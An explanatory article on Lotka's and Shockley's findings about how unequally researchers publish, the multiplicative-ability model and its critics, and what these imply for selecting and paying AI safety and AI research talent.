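# Shockley's multiplicative model of research productivity and its use in arguments about AI research talent

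## What did Lotka and Shockley find about how unevenly researchers publish?

Shockley's multiplicative model of research productivity is the hypothesis that a researcher's output is the product, not the sum, of several abilities, so that someone who is a little better at each ends up far ahead. William Shockley (1910–1989), an American physicist who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize for the transistor, published the model in 1957 to explain why a few people in American laboratories wrote most of the papers and many wrote none. The statistician Alfred Lotka had described a similar inequality in 1926. The essayist Gwern Branwen and writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have since used such models to argue that researchers differ enormously in impact. Related arguments concern whom to fund in AI safety and what automating AI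 research would yield.

Shockley found that researchers' publication rates differed by a factor of fifty or more. The size of the gap was surprising because trained people usually perform much alike at a simple task. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, gives the example of the 100-metre final at the 2016 Olympics, which Usain Bolt won in 9.81 seconds. The third-placed runner finished in 9.91 seconds, one per cent slower.

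### Bell curves, lognormals and power laws

Height follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review for the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel and Todd (2021) put the standard deviation of height among American men (roughly, the typical distance from the average) at about 4% of the average. A man taller than 99% of American men is therefore only about 10% taller than average.

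A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. Logarithms turn ratios into distances, so each equal step along that curve multiplies the quantity by the same amount. The log spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. With σ = 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the middle publishes 2.7 times as much as the median researcher, and a researcher two standard deviations above publishes 7.4 times as much. For a number of papers N the formula is

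P(N) = 1/(Nσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln N − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the average of ln N.

In a power law, the frequency of a value falls as a fixed power of that value. If the power is two, doubling the number of papers cuts the number of authors to a quarter, whether from 1 paper to 2 or from 100 to 200. In the upper tail of a lognormal distribution, each doubling cuts the frequency by a larger factor than the one before.

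Both distributions are heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Among the quantities that Daniel and Todd class as heavy-tailed, the top 1% account for anywhere from 4% to more than 80% of the total. They advise asking how heavy a tail is before drawing conclusions from its existence.

### Lotka's chemists and physicists

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted names in two sources. One was the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which covered nearly all current work in chemistry. He used only names beginning with A or B and removed firms, which left 6,891 people. The other was Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik*, a set of tables of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900, with 1,325 names. The chemistry data therefore measured only volume, while the physics data had some filter for quality.

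| Entries per person | Chemists | Chemists, % | Physicists, % | Inverse-square rule, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 1,059 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 493 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last column shows Lotka's law, in which the share of authors with n papers is C/n². The shares must add up to one, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so C is 6/π², or about 0.61. About 61% of authors should therefore have a single paper. When Lotka fitted the exponent to the data, he got 2.02 for the physicists, using the first 17 points, and 1.89 for the chemists, using the first 30. He left out the later points because they covered too few people to give a steady count.

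The entries in Lotka's table for the chemists add up to about 22,900. The 58% of people with one entry supplied 17% of these, and the top tenth supplied a little over half. About seventy people, 1% of the group, had more than thirty entries each and together supplied a sixth of the total.

The law can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers of papers. The average number of papers per author is the sum of n × C/n², which is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and that series grows without limit. The law therefore needs a ceiling on how many papers one person can publish. A ceiling of 100 papers gives an average of about 3.2, close to the chemists' actual 3.3. The exact ceiling has a limited effect because the series grows so slowly that each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds only about 1.4 papers to the average.

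The biochemist Emil Abderhalden topped Lotka's table with 346 entries in ten years, and the next person had 114. Lotka suggested treating such figures separately, because nobody produced that much unassisted. He had credited every joint paper to its senior author, which widens the gap between the head of a laboratory and everyone who works there. Later writers applied Lotka's law to fields as distant as the humanities and map librarianship. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, went back to the original counts to correct misapplications of the law.

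### Shockley's laboratories

Shockley first presented his study in 1954, while on leave from Bell Labs to work in an evaluation group at the US Defense Department, and published it in 1957 in a journal for radio engineers. (His later advocacy of eugenics isolated him from colleagues, friends and family.) He studied the employees of particular laboratories, so his data included people who had published nothing, whereas Lotka could count only people who appeared in an index.

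Shockley counted the papers of roughly 160 people at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, over four years and found that about half had none. The physicist Clarence Zener later reworked the same data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968). He gives 161 men and 258 papers, an average of 1.6 each, and describes the group without papers more loosely as "more than a third". Shockley also counted papers for roughly 180 people at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a division of the National Bureau of Standards and the physics department at Columbia University, and he counted patents for industrial laboratories. He found that output was uneven in every group he examined.

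Shockley justified counting papers by arguing that quantity and scientific standing go together. The best evidence of the time came from Wayne Dennis, who in 1954 studied 71 members of the US National Academy of Sciences along with eminent Europeans. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that Dennis found the highly productive had almost without exception become eminent. This is weaker support than it sounds, because he studied people who were already eminent. The same chapter notes that technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred papers, and that most productive scientists never make a lasting contribution. Paper counts probably tell us something about research ability, but a researcher with fifty times as many papers has not necessarily produced fifty times as much value.

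Joint authorship was an obvious possible explanation for the unevenness, because a group leader who signs every paper will look extremely productive. Shockley recounted the Brookhaven papers, giving each author of a two-author paper half credit, and the distribution stayed just as lopsided. This corrects for double counting but not for the advantage of having ten assistants. He also considered age, since any laboratory mixes newcomers with people in mid-career, but concluded that it could not account for a spread this wide.

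Much of the evidence that the distribution is lognormal, and not just lopsided, comes from the Brookhaven data. Shockley plotted output on a logarithmic scale against each person's rank, with the rank scale stretched so that a lognormal distribution forms a straight line. He had to decide how many people to count in the group, because each person's percentile depends on the total, and people with zero papers can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale. He chose the number by trial and error, keeping 95 people and setting aside the other 85 as unlikely to publish in the fields his index covered. With 95, the points lie close to a line, except for the two most extreme people.

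It was reasonable to leave some people out, since a national laboratory employs many staff whose work would never appear in a physics index. But Shockley chose the number to leave out that made the line straight, then treated the straight line as a finding. With that much freedom, other distributions could have fit too, and the two people who miss the line are at the extremes, where the candidate distributions differ most.

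Zener showed that at least one other distribution does pass. He assumed that output is the product of three factors, each equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. Once he chose three factors, the average number of papers determined the whole curve. That curve closely matched the Los Alamos figures and reproduced the departures from a lognormal that Shockley had noticed in his own data.

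### How much do the top 1% produce?

To turn these curves into shares of output, suppose that the researcher at the 95th percentile publishes forty times as much as the researcher at the 10th, roughly the gap Shockley reported. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the middle and the 10th lies 1.28 below it, so the two are 2.93 apart. Dividing the natural logarithm of 40, which is 3.69, by 2.93 gives σ ≈ 1.26.

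For a lognormal, the top slice's share of total output is Φ(σ − z), where z is the number of standard deviations at which the slice begins and Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x. The top 10% begin at z = 1.28, so their share is Φ(−0.02), or about 49%. The top 1% begin at z = 2.33, so their share is Φ(−1.07), or about 14%. These shares are close to those of Lotka's chemists, among whom the top 10% produced a little over half of the output and the top 1% produced a sixth.

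Daniel and Todd report a much less unequal distribution. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4.0% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations, while the top 10% write 24% of the papers. The paper shares correspond to a σ of about 0.57, which reduces the gap between the 10th and 95th percentiles from fortyfold to about fivefold. They also note that 4.0% is barely more than the 3.7% that a bell curve gives for the top 1% in jobs such as cooking.

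Both sets of figures can be right, because they describe different people. The numbers for long careers come from a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted in 2016 to 2,887 physicists. The sample included only physicists with at least ten papers, at least one paper in every five years, and a career of twenty years or more. These criteria exclude nearly all of the least productive researchers, including people who leave after a doctorate and the half of Los Alamos researchers who published nothing in four years. A long career also evens out dry spells, whereas someone who publishes once every five years will usually have one paper in a four-year window and sometimes none.

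Widening the population raises the top researchers' share of papers. If the 95 people Shockley kept in his Brookhaven sample had a σ of 1.26, their top tenth wrote 49% of the papers. Adding back the other 85, with no papers each, raises the share written by the top tenth of all 180 to about 65%, though nobody's output has changed. The widest example is a study of more than 15 million scientists cited in *Productivity of a Scientist*. Fewer than 1% of them published every year from 1996 to 2011, but that group produced 41.7% of all papers.

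A more select group is not always a more equal one. Sinatra's rule selects for persistence, whereas groups selected for success often have heavier tails. Among scientists with at least one full paper's worth of credit in *Nature* between 1958 and 2008, the top 1% hold 14% of the credit. A claim about "the top 1% of researchers" therefore means little unless the reader knows which researchers were counted.

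### Lognormal or power law?

Shockley's lognormal curve has held up reasonably well on larger data. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows a lognormal fitted to more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature, for 1969–2004. The chapter adds that reliably telling a lognormal from a power law often takes a great deal of data, more than Lotka had.

A lognormal with a large σ is hard to distinguish from a power law on a graph. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola that bends downwards, but the bend is gentle when σ is large. At σ = 1.26, the lognormal has a slope of −2, which is Lotka's exponent, at about five times the median output, and the slope only reaches −3 at about twenty-four times the median. Few people publish that much, so the points there are scattered and a straight line appears to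 fit them.

The choice of curve matters a great deal for guessing how good the best unseen researcher might be, though Daniel and Todd observe that it hardly matters for describing the people already counted, since any curve that fits will do. On Zener's curve, nobody can publish more than eight times the average. On a lognormal with σ = 1.26, one person in a thousand exceeds twenty-two times the average. Lotka's law without a cutoff has no limit. Zener's curve also gives the top 1% about 6% of output, less than half of what the lognormal gives them.

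*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) is the broadest attempt to settle which distribution fits best. It compares seven distributions on each of 229 samples of individual output, in jobs ranging from film director to bank teller. A power law with an exponential cutoff, which behaves like a power law over most of its range and then drops off faster at the top, fit best in 49% of the samples. The lognormal fit best in 6% and the pure power law in 2%.

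Fifty-four of the samples cover researchers, one for each academic field. Joo and colleagues assigned 34 of these fields to the power law with a cutoff, 9 to the lognormal, 3 to the pure power law and 1 to the exponential distribution, and left 7 undecided. The 34 are weaker evidence against Shockley than they appear, because the first step, a statistical test of fit, decided only 13 fields, 9 of them in favour of the lognormal, including mathematics, statistics and genetics. Rules of parsimony then settled most of the other 41. One of these rules favours families of curves that can take fewer shapes. Joo and colleagues class the lognormal as a flexible family, so they resolve any tie between it and the power law with a cutoff in favour of the latter.

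They defend the rule with a simulation in which the full procedure picked the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the rule. Daniel and Todd are unconvinced by this kind of work in general and doubt its statistical methods. The safer conclusion is that, for researchers, a pure power law rarely fits best, and that it is still mostly unsettled whether a lognormal or a power law that tapers off fits better.

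Joo and colleagues also attach a cause to each shape. They take a lognormal as a sign of feedback, in which past output raises future output. Shockley had explained the same shape without feedback, as the result of abilities that multiply together. Lotka was wary from the start of inferring a cause from a distribution's shape. He wrote that the form alone "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations".

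## Why would abilities multiply, and is that the right explanation?

Shockley offered several tentative explanations for the lognormal curve. He titled that part of his paper "Speculations on the origin of the log-normal distribution", and Daniel and Todd stress that his explanations are only speculations.

One of Shockley's explanations concerns the number of ideas a person can hold in mind at once. Suppose an invention requires combining four ideas. Someone who can hold only four has one possible combination, while someone who can hold six has (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 15, so 50% more capacity gives fifteen times as many possible inventions. In effect, a single ability enters the product four times. The weak point is that Shockley counted combinations, most of which are useless. If testing them in a laboratory is the slow part of the work, fifteen times as many candidates won't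 yield fifteen times as many inventions.

Shockley also drew an analogy with chemistry, where a small rise in temperature can greatly speed up a reaction. If people differ slightly in "mental temperature", their rates of output could differ enormously.

The explanation that later writers took up starts from what it takes to publish a paper. Shockley listed eight requirements:

1. thinking of a good problem
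2. being able to work on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with revisions

If output is the product of all eight factors, N = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈, a researcher who is 50% better at each publishes 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much. If output were the sum of the factors instead, the same researcher would publish 50% more. Multiplication also means that if any factor is zero, output is zero, so a brilliant researcher who never submits anything publishes nothing.

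Some abilities on Shockley's list do look like strict requirements, because a paper needs a problem to address. Colleagues can more easily make up for a lack of others. A co-author can do the writing, and a head of laboratory can decide when to stop. The more a team can make up for one member's weakness, the less that person's output behaves like a product of their individual abilities.

### From a product to a lognormal

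Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N = ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F₈.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, whatever their individual distributions, as long as none of them dominates. So ln N is roughly normal and N is roughly lognormal. How closely N follows a lognormal depends on the number of factors and their distributions. Zener's proposed curve, for instance, approaches a lognormal only when there are many factors.

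The same sum shows how much people must differ in each ability. Variances of independent quantities add, so if each of the eight factors has log spread σ_f, σ² = 8σ_f². Shockley's fortyfold gap implied σ ≈ 1.26, which makes σ_f about 0.45. A researcher one standard deviation above the middle in a given ability must therefore be e^0.45, or about 1.56, times as good at it as the median researcher. That gap is smaller than the one in output, but much larger than the one in height, where the equivalent figure is about 1.04.

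Abilities probably aren't independent, though. Daniel and Todd point out that people who do well on one cognitive task tend to do well on others. If each pair of log abilities has correlation ρ, each of the eight also varies together with the seven others, and the formula becomes

σ² = 8σ_f²(1 + 7ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, σ_f falls to about 0.25 and the ratio to about 1.29. Modest differences can then produce Shockley's spread, but only because the same people have most of the advantages.

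Correlation also changes what an exceptional researcher looks like. With σ = 1.26, about one person in 200 has 25 times the median output. If the abilities are independent, only about one in 850,000 is at least 50% better than the median in all eight. Nearly everyone at the 25-fold level is therefore far ahead in some abilities and ordinary in others, and on average they are below the median in 1.3 of the eight. With ρ = 0.3, only about one in six of these researchers is below the median in any of the eight. Shockley's example of someone who is 50% better in every ability thus describes a star researcher fairly well if abilities are correlated, but poorly if they are independent.

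### Gwern's pipeline

Gwern Branwen treated the abilities as stages of a process in *Leaky Pipelines* (2014). A scientist has ideas, does background research, runs experiments, writes papers, gets them published, influences other scientists and then starts again with new ideas. Each stage needs a different skill and can only use the output of the previous stage. Someone who is somewhat better than average at every stage may therefore produce far more important work.

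This goes further than Shockley. Shockley's eight abilities all concern getting papers into print, whereas Gwern's conclusion is about important work, which paper counts don't measure. Gwern's pipeline is also a loop. If influence on other scientists feeds back into a researcher's next ideas, early success helps cause later success, and part of the final gap between researchers doesn't come from ability.

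Success rates in a pipeline also have a ceiling that Shockley's arithmetic lacks, because none can exceed 100%. A researcher can be 50% better than average at a stage only if the average success rate there is two-thirds or lower. The 25-fold advantage requires this at all eight stages, so the average researcher would finish at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, of the projects they start. That may be true of raw ideas, but it's much less likely for projects that have already reached the laboratory.

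Gwern backs up the 25-fold figure with a short simulation. The program draws eight numbers from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies them. Over 100,000 repetitions, the products average 25.59.

This is Shockley's calculation again with random noise added. The average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages, so any distribution with a mean of 1.5 would give an average of about 25.6. The simulation therefore can't test whether output is lognormal, even though its function is called "simulateLogNormal". Gwern's factors couldn't produce a lognormal anyway, because lognormal values are always positive. A normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 gives a negative number about 7% of the time, so about a third of the simulated researchers have negative output.

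Gwern connects the pipeline to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer modelled production as a series of steps in which one failure can ruin the whole product. Suppose four workers each handle one step. If three succeed 90% of the time, replacing a fourth who succeeds 80% of the time with one who succeeds 90% raises the team's success rate by 7.3 percentage points. If the other three succeed only half the time, the same replacement adds 1.25 points. A strong worker adds more to a strong team, so the most able people gather in the same few firms.

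If laboratories work this way, abilities do multiply, but many of them are the abilities of a researcher's colleagues. A productive researcher's paper count therefore partly reflects colleagues who are also unusually good.

### Could the extra factors be circumstances?

Zener encountered this possibility when he tried to count the factors. He had matched Shockley's Los Alamos data with three, which pleased him because he had told students for years that research demands curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. In *Statistical Theories of Success* (Zener, 1970), he needed eight factors to match Lotka's data on chemists. Seven were needed to match data on 1,539 clinical chemists, all members of one professional society.

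He attributed the increase in factors to greater variety within the groups. People in one laboratory share the same equipment and support, so he took their three factors to be personal. Members of a professional society work in different places, and he suggested that their four extra factors were time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. For Lotka's chemists he added one more, the overlap between a person's field and what *Chemical Abstracts* covered. This gave him eight factors, the same number as Shockley, but only three of them described the researcher.

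The labels are guesswork, since Zener measured none of these things. The count of eight is also fragile, because he based it on the ratio between the most prolific chemist's output and the average. That chemist was Emil Abderhalden, whom Lotka had suggested treating separately. Applying Zener's rule to the runner-up gives six, although the eight-factor curve did fit the rest of the chemists well. Correlation between factors makes the count even less certain, because by Zener's calculation two perfectly correlated factors look like 1.59 independent ones. Still, Zener's curves show that differences in working conditions can produce the same kind of inequality as differences in ability.

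### Does success breed success?

Under cumulative advantage, early success brings resources and attention that produce further success. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the passage in the Gospel of Matthew about the rich getting richer.

This can produce a lognormal by the same mathematics as Shockley's model, with years in place of abilities. Suppose equally able researchers start at the same rate of output, and each year multiplies a researcher's rate by a random factor, so those already ahead gain more from a good year. After twenty years, the logarithm of the rate is a sum of twenty random terms. To reach σ = 1.26, each year needs a log spread of only 1.26/√20, or about 0.28, which means a good year raises output by about a third. Twenty years of this random variation would produce Shockley's fortyfold gap between people of identical ability.

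*Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (Petersen, Wang and Stanley, 2009) analyzes careers in six leading journals, using about 350,000 articles. It splits credit for each paper among its authors and compares the paper's citations with the average for that journal and year. Career totals remain heavy-tailed after these adjustments, with similar curves in all six journals, so large teams and older papers are less likely to explain the inequality. But the results don't show that success caused more success, because fixed differences in ability could produce the same career totals.

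In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a model of cumulative advantage in which people who have already published more are more likely to publish the next paper. Zener compared it with Lotka's data and found that it fitted the most prolific chemists poorly, while his own eight-factor model fitted well. This counts against Simon's equations, but not necessarily against cumulative advantage in general, because other forms of feedback produce different curves.

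### A random walk with identical researchers

Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2023) challenge Shockley most directly in *Scientific productivity as a random walk*. They tracked the publications of 2,085 computer science professors at PhD-granting universities in the US and Canada from 1980 to 2016, then built a model in which everyone has the same ability.

Each simulated professor starts with a random number of papers in the first year. Each year after that, the model adds or subtracts a random amount, but output can never fall below zero. Small changes are the most common, and increases and decreases are about equally likely. The typical change falls from about 4.5 papers in the early years to 3.5 after year 13. The same rules apply to everyone at the same career stage.

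Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 careers of 21 years each. The career totals were statistically indistinguishable from a lognormal distribution, even though the simulation added yearly changes rather than multiplying abilities. This is partly because output can't fall below zero, so a career total can be far above the average but not equally far below it. Shockley had considered whether co-authorship could account for his curve, but not whether chance alone could produce it among people of equal skill.

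The model also matched when in a career the best year tends to come, which the researchers hadn't built in. Other comparisons went less well:

- Real professors published nothing in 15% of years, against 9% in the simulation.
- By the fifth year, the most productive real professors had pulled further ahead than the most productive simulated ones.
- Real output was steadier from year to year. Simply guessing that people would repeat last year's output predicted the next year better than the model did.
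- The real career totals weren't quite lognormal, because too many people had published very little. (Shockley had dealt with a similar surplus by leaving people out.)

Most of these misfits indicate that professors differ from one another in some lasting way, and that the random walk understates the inequality Shockley wanted to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lasting differences come from the size of research groups and from jobs, such as university administration, that leave no time for research. Lasting differences in ability would look the same in their data. So the study undermines the inference from a lognormal curve to unequal ability, but it doesn't show that researchers are equally able.

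### Do abilities multiply in ordinary jobs?

Psychologists have tested multiplication directly by measuring people's traits and their performance separately. Much of this research is about whether ability and motivation multiply. If they do, ability should make more difference to performance among motivated workers than among unmotivated ones. If they add, ability should make the same difference for everyone, and extra ability can make up for low motivation.

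*A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 40 to 55 samples, depending on the analysis, with between 8,507 and 11,283 people. Of the variance in job performance that ability and motivation explained, their separate effects accounted for about 91%, and their interaction, meaning the extra effect of having both, accounted for 9%. The paper concluded that the effects of the two traits add.

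The 9% figure is weaker evidence against the multiplicative model than it looks. Suppose that performance is exactly ability times motivation, that the two are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of 45% of its average. If both are scaled to average 1 and written as 1 + a and 1 + m, performance is 1 + a + m + am. The variances of a and m are 0.2025 each, and the variance of the interaction term, am, is 0.041, or 9% of the total. With standard deviations of 20%, the interaction's share would be 2%, because a product is close to a sum when people don't differ much.

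A better reason to doubt multiplication is that the interactions between ability and motivation often didn't fit it. If the two multiplied, ability would matter more among more motivated people, but this was not consistently true even where an interaction appeared.

Critics led by Jeffrey Vancouver argued in 2021 that the statistical method credits the separate effects of ability and motivation with variance that belongs to their interaction. They gave the example of a strong man with no wish to lift a barbell, who lifts nothing. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied the same year in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. They applied the critics' preferred test to 69 data sets and found no significant interaction in 90% of the analyses. That is only moderate evidence against an interaction, because the samples in the original meta-analysis averaged around 200 people and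 interactions are hard to detect in groups that small. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also answered that people with no ability or no motivation never get hired or soon leave.

That answer works less well for research. More than a third of Shockley's Los Alamos staff published nothing in four years, and a product differs most from a sum near zero. Ratings may also hide multiplication. If a supervisor gives one extra point each time a worker's output doubles, the ratings follow the logarithm of output, and a true product will look like a sum. Daniel and Todd, who describe the debate without taking a side, note that it rests mostly on typical jobs, not on complex work such as science. The results are a good reason not to assume that traits multiply everywhere, but they are weak evidence on whether Shockley's eight traits do.

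### What data could settle it?

Fitting a curve to the distribution can't identify its cause, however many authors the data cover. Multiplied abilities, unequal working conditions, compounding luck and a random walk with a floor can all produce something close to a lognormal. Small changes to a multiplicative process can also produce a different curve. Daniel and Todd note that such a process may yield a power law if output can't fall below some positive minimum, or if the number of factors varies at random.

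Following the same people over time would help distinguish the explanations. If fixed abilities cause the inequality, the log spread of annual output should stay about the same throughout a career, and the same people should stay on top. If luck compounds as in the twenty-year example, the log spread should grow with the square root of time, so it would be twice as large in year 20 as in year 5. In a random walk with identical researchers, the leaders should also keep changing. The steadiness that Zhang and colleagues found counts against pure chance, but doesn't show whether ability or circumstances keep people in place.

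Researchers who change jobs could help separate the effect of ability from that of facilities and colleagues. Their output should change with their surroundings if facilities and colleagues matter most, and stay much the same if ability does. Grants offer another test, because applicants who narrowly win funding and those who narrowly miss it should be about equally able. If the winners went on to produce more, that would be evidence of cumulative advantage.

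None of this would show that abilities multiply rather than add. To show that, someone would have to measure the abilities separately, before the papers appear, or record how many projects each researcher starts, completes, writes up and submits. If Shockley was right, being better at writing up should add more papers for researchers who complete many projects than for those who complete few, and a researcher who is very weak at one stage should publish little, however good they are at the others.

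## Does the model justify betting on a few AI safety researchers?

Shockley concluded from his curve that outstanding researchers are rarely overpaid, although he had not settled what caused the curve. He compared researchers' salaries with their output and found that output rose three to five times as steeply as pay, so someone who earned 10% more typically published 30% to 50% more. At that rate, a researcher who publishes ten times as much as a colleague earns only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much, and each of their papers costs the laboratory about a fifth as much in salary, or less. Shockley suggested that many government laboratories struggled because their top salaries were too low to keep the most creative people.

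Shockley was comparing different people, though, so his figures don't show that a 10% raise makes anyone publish more. Salaries also pay for work that produces no papers, such as running a department. To profit from the gap between pay and output, an employer has to recognise outstanding researchers before seeing the papers they will write once hired.

### What AI researchers' pay can tell us

AI companies now pay some researchers far more than Shockley's laboratories did. In 2025 Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this figure. Tulloch declined, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. *AI researcher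 Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new models and its assistant, Muse.

In July 2025, the press reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A co-founder of the rival company Anthropic said that the offers were real and cheap for the value such people create, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, recounts the dispute and argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the researcher. If hiring a researcher would add $50 million to a company's profits, and losing them to a competitor would cost it $50 million, the company can sensibly bid up to $100 million for $50 million of output.

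Pay also depends on how much money a researcher's decisions affect. For two equally able researchers, saving 1% of a computing budget is worth $10 million to an employer if the budget is $1 billion, but only $10,000 if it is $1 million. Companies also pay for knowledge that a whole team acquired at great expense, not just for individual ability. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, Chinese companies hire researchers for the "recipes" they carry from previous employers, such as how to mix training data and which approaches have already failed.

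*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a better method to infer productivity from money, asking researchers what they would pay for more research inputs. Someone who can do more with extra equipment should be willing to pay more for it. The resulting productivity estimates are very skewed, and the estimated gain from allocating inputs more efficiently is very large. But these estimates require further assumptions and depend on researchers judging their own productivity correctly.

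### The effective altruist case

The argument for concentrating money on a few people assumes that researchers' output is very unequal and that a funder can tell in advance who will produce the most. Daniel and Todd distinguish between output measured afterwards (ex-post performance) and output that someone could have predicted (ex-ante performance). Their best guess is that ex-ante performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work where output has no practical ceiling. They call this debatable and say it rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed. After the review, they were "a little less confident" that very heavy-tailed ex-ante performance is widespread, and they think common arguments for it are often too hasty.

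In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a shorter version of the review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that when output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, employers should invest heavily in advertising jobs and selecting applicants, and people choosing a career should care a great deal about small improvements in how well a field suits them. Daniel now works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. But the review contains no data on AI safety researchers, so applying its conclusions to them is an argument by analogy. Its evidence on research comes mainly from citations and mathematics, not from Shockley's data.

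80,000 Hours gives the multiplicative model as one reason to expect heavy tails, with intelligence, effort and social skills as examples of abilities that might multiply. But multiplying abilities produces heavy tails only if the abilities vary a lot or there are many of them. If those three abilities are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15% of its average, the top 1% of people produce only about 1.9% of the total, less than the 3.7% for jobs such as cooking.

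### From past output to predicted output

Suppose that output Y is the product of two independent factors, X and X′, and that a funder can measure only X. Daniel and Todd derive the best prediction as follows:

E[Y | X] = E[X·X′ | X] = X·E[X′].

E[X′] is the average of the unmeasured factor and is the same for everyone, so predicted output is X times a constant and exactly as unequal as X. If X is normally distributed intelligence and X′ is lognormally distributed luck, then actual output is heavy-tailed and intelligence predicts it, but predicted output is normally distributed. Similarly, people who buy more lottery tickets win more on average, but a forecast of their winnings is only as unequal as the number of tickets they bought.

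The case for betting on a few researchers therefore depends on how many of the factors a funder can measure. If Shockley's eight abilities are independent and have a combined σ of 1.26, a funder who can measure two of them perfectly but knows nothing about the other six can make predictions with a log spread of 1.26 × √(2/8) = 0.63. These predictions correlate 0.5 with the logarithm of output.

Output is easier to predict when abilities are correlated, because measuring one ability also helps predict the others. If every pair of log abilities has a correlation of 0.3, predictions based on the same two abilities correlate 0.77 with log output. Daniel and Todd rely on this when they suggest that a test of general mental ability could stand in for many separate skills. Such a test helps only with the abilities it reflects, which may not include the determination to submit a paper.

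### What selection is worth

Suppose a funder gives equal grants to the tenth of candidates with the highest forecast output, and the forecast and the logarithm of output are jointly normally distributed. If the forecast has correlation r with log output, the funded candidates produce on average Φ(rσ − z)/q times the average for all candidates. Here σ is the standard deviation of log output, q is the fraction funded, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is the point above which a fraction q of that distribution lies. For the top tenth, z = 1.28. With σ = 1.26 and r = 0.5, the funded candidates produce Φ(0.63 − 1.28)/0.1, or about 2.6, times the average. A perfect forecast would give 4.9, and a useless one would give 1.

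| Correlation of forecast with log output | Top 10% funded, σ = 1.26 | Top 1% funded, σ = 1.26 | Top 10% funded, σ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 14.3 | 2.4 |

The last column uses the spread among scientists with long careers. A funder choosing among established researchers gains much less from selection than Shockley's figures suggest, even with perfect foresight.

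The table supports the advice to advertise widely. At a correlation of 0.5, a funder with ten places who attracts 1,000 applicants instead of 100 raises the average output of those chosen from 2.6 to 4.5 times that of a typical applicant, provided the extra applicants are as good as the first hundred. But at the same correlation, funding the top-ranked tenth of applicants would select only slightly more than half of those who turn out to be in the top 1%, and funding just the top-ranked 1% would select about one in eight of them. About seven in ten of the people funded would produce less than forecast, because a few large successes pull the average up.

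The career advice holds up less well. 80,000 Hours says that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make expected output several times higher. With Shockley's σ of 1.26 and perfect foresight, moving to the 90th multiplies output by 1.7 and moving to the 95th by 2.8. If predicted and actual log output have a correlation of 0.5, those factors fall to 1.3 and 1.7. For the move to the 95th to triple expected output, the log of predicted output would need a standard deviation of 1.37, so predicted output would have to be more unequal than actual output is under Shockley's σ.

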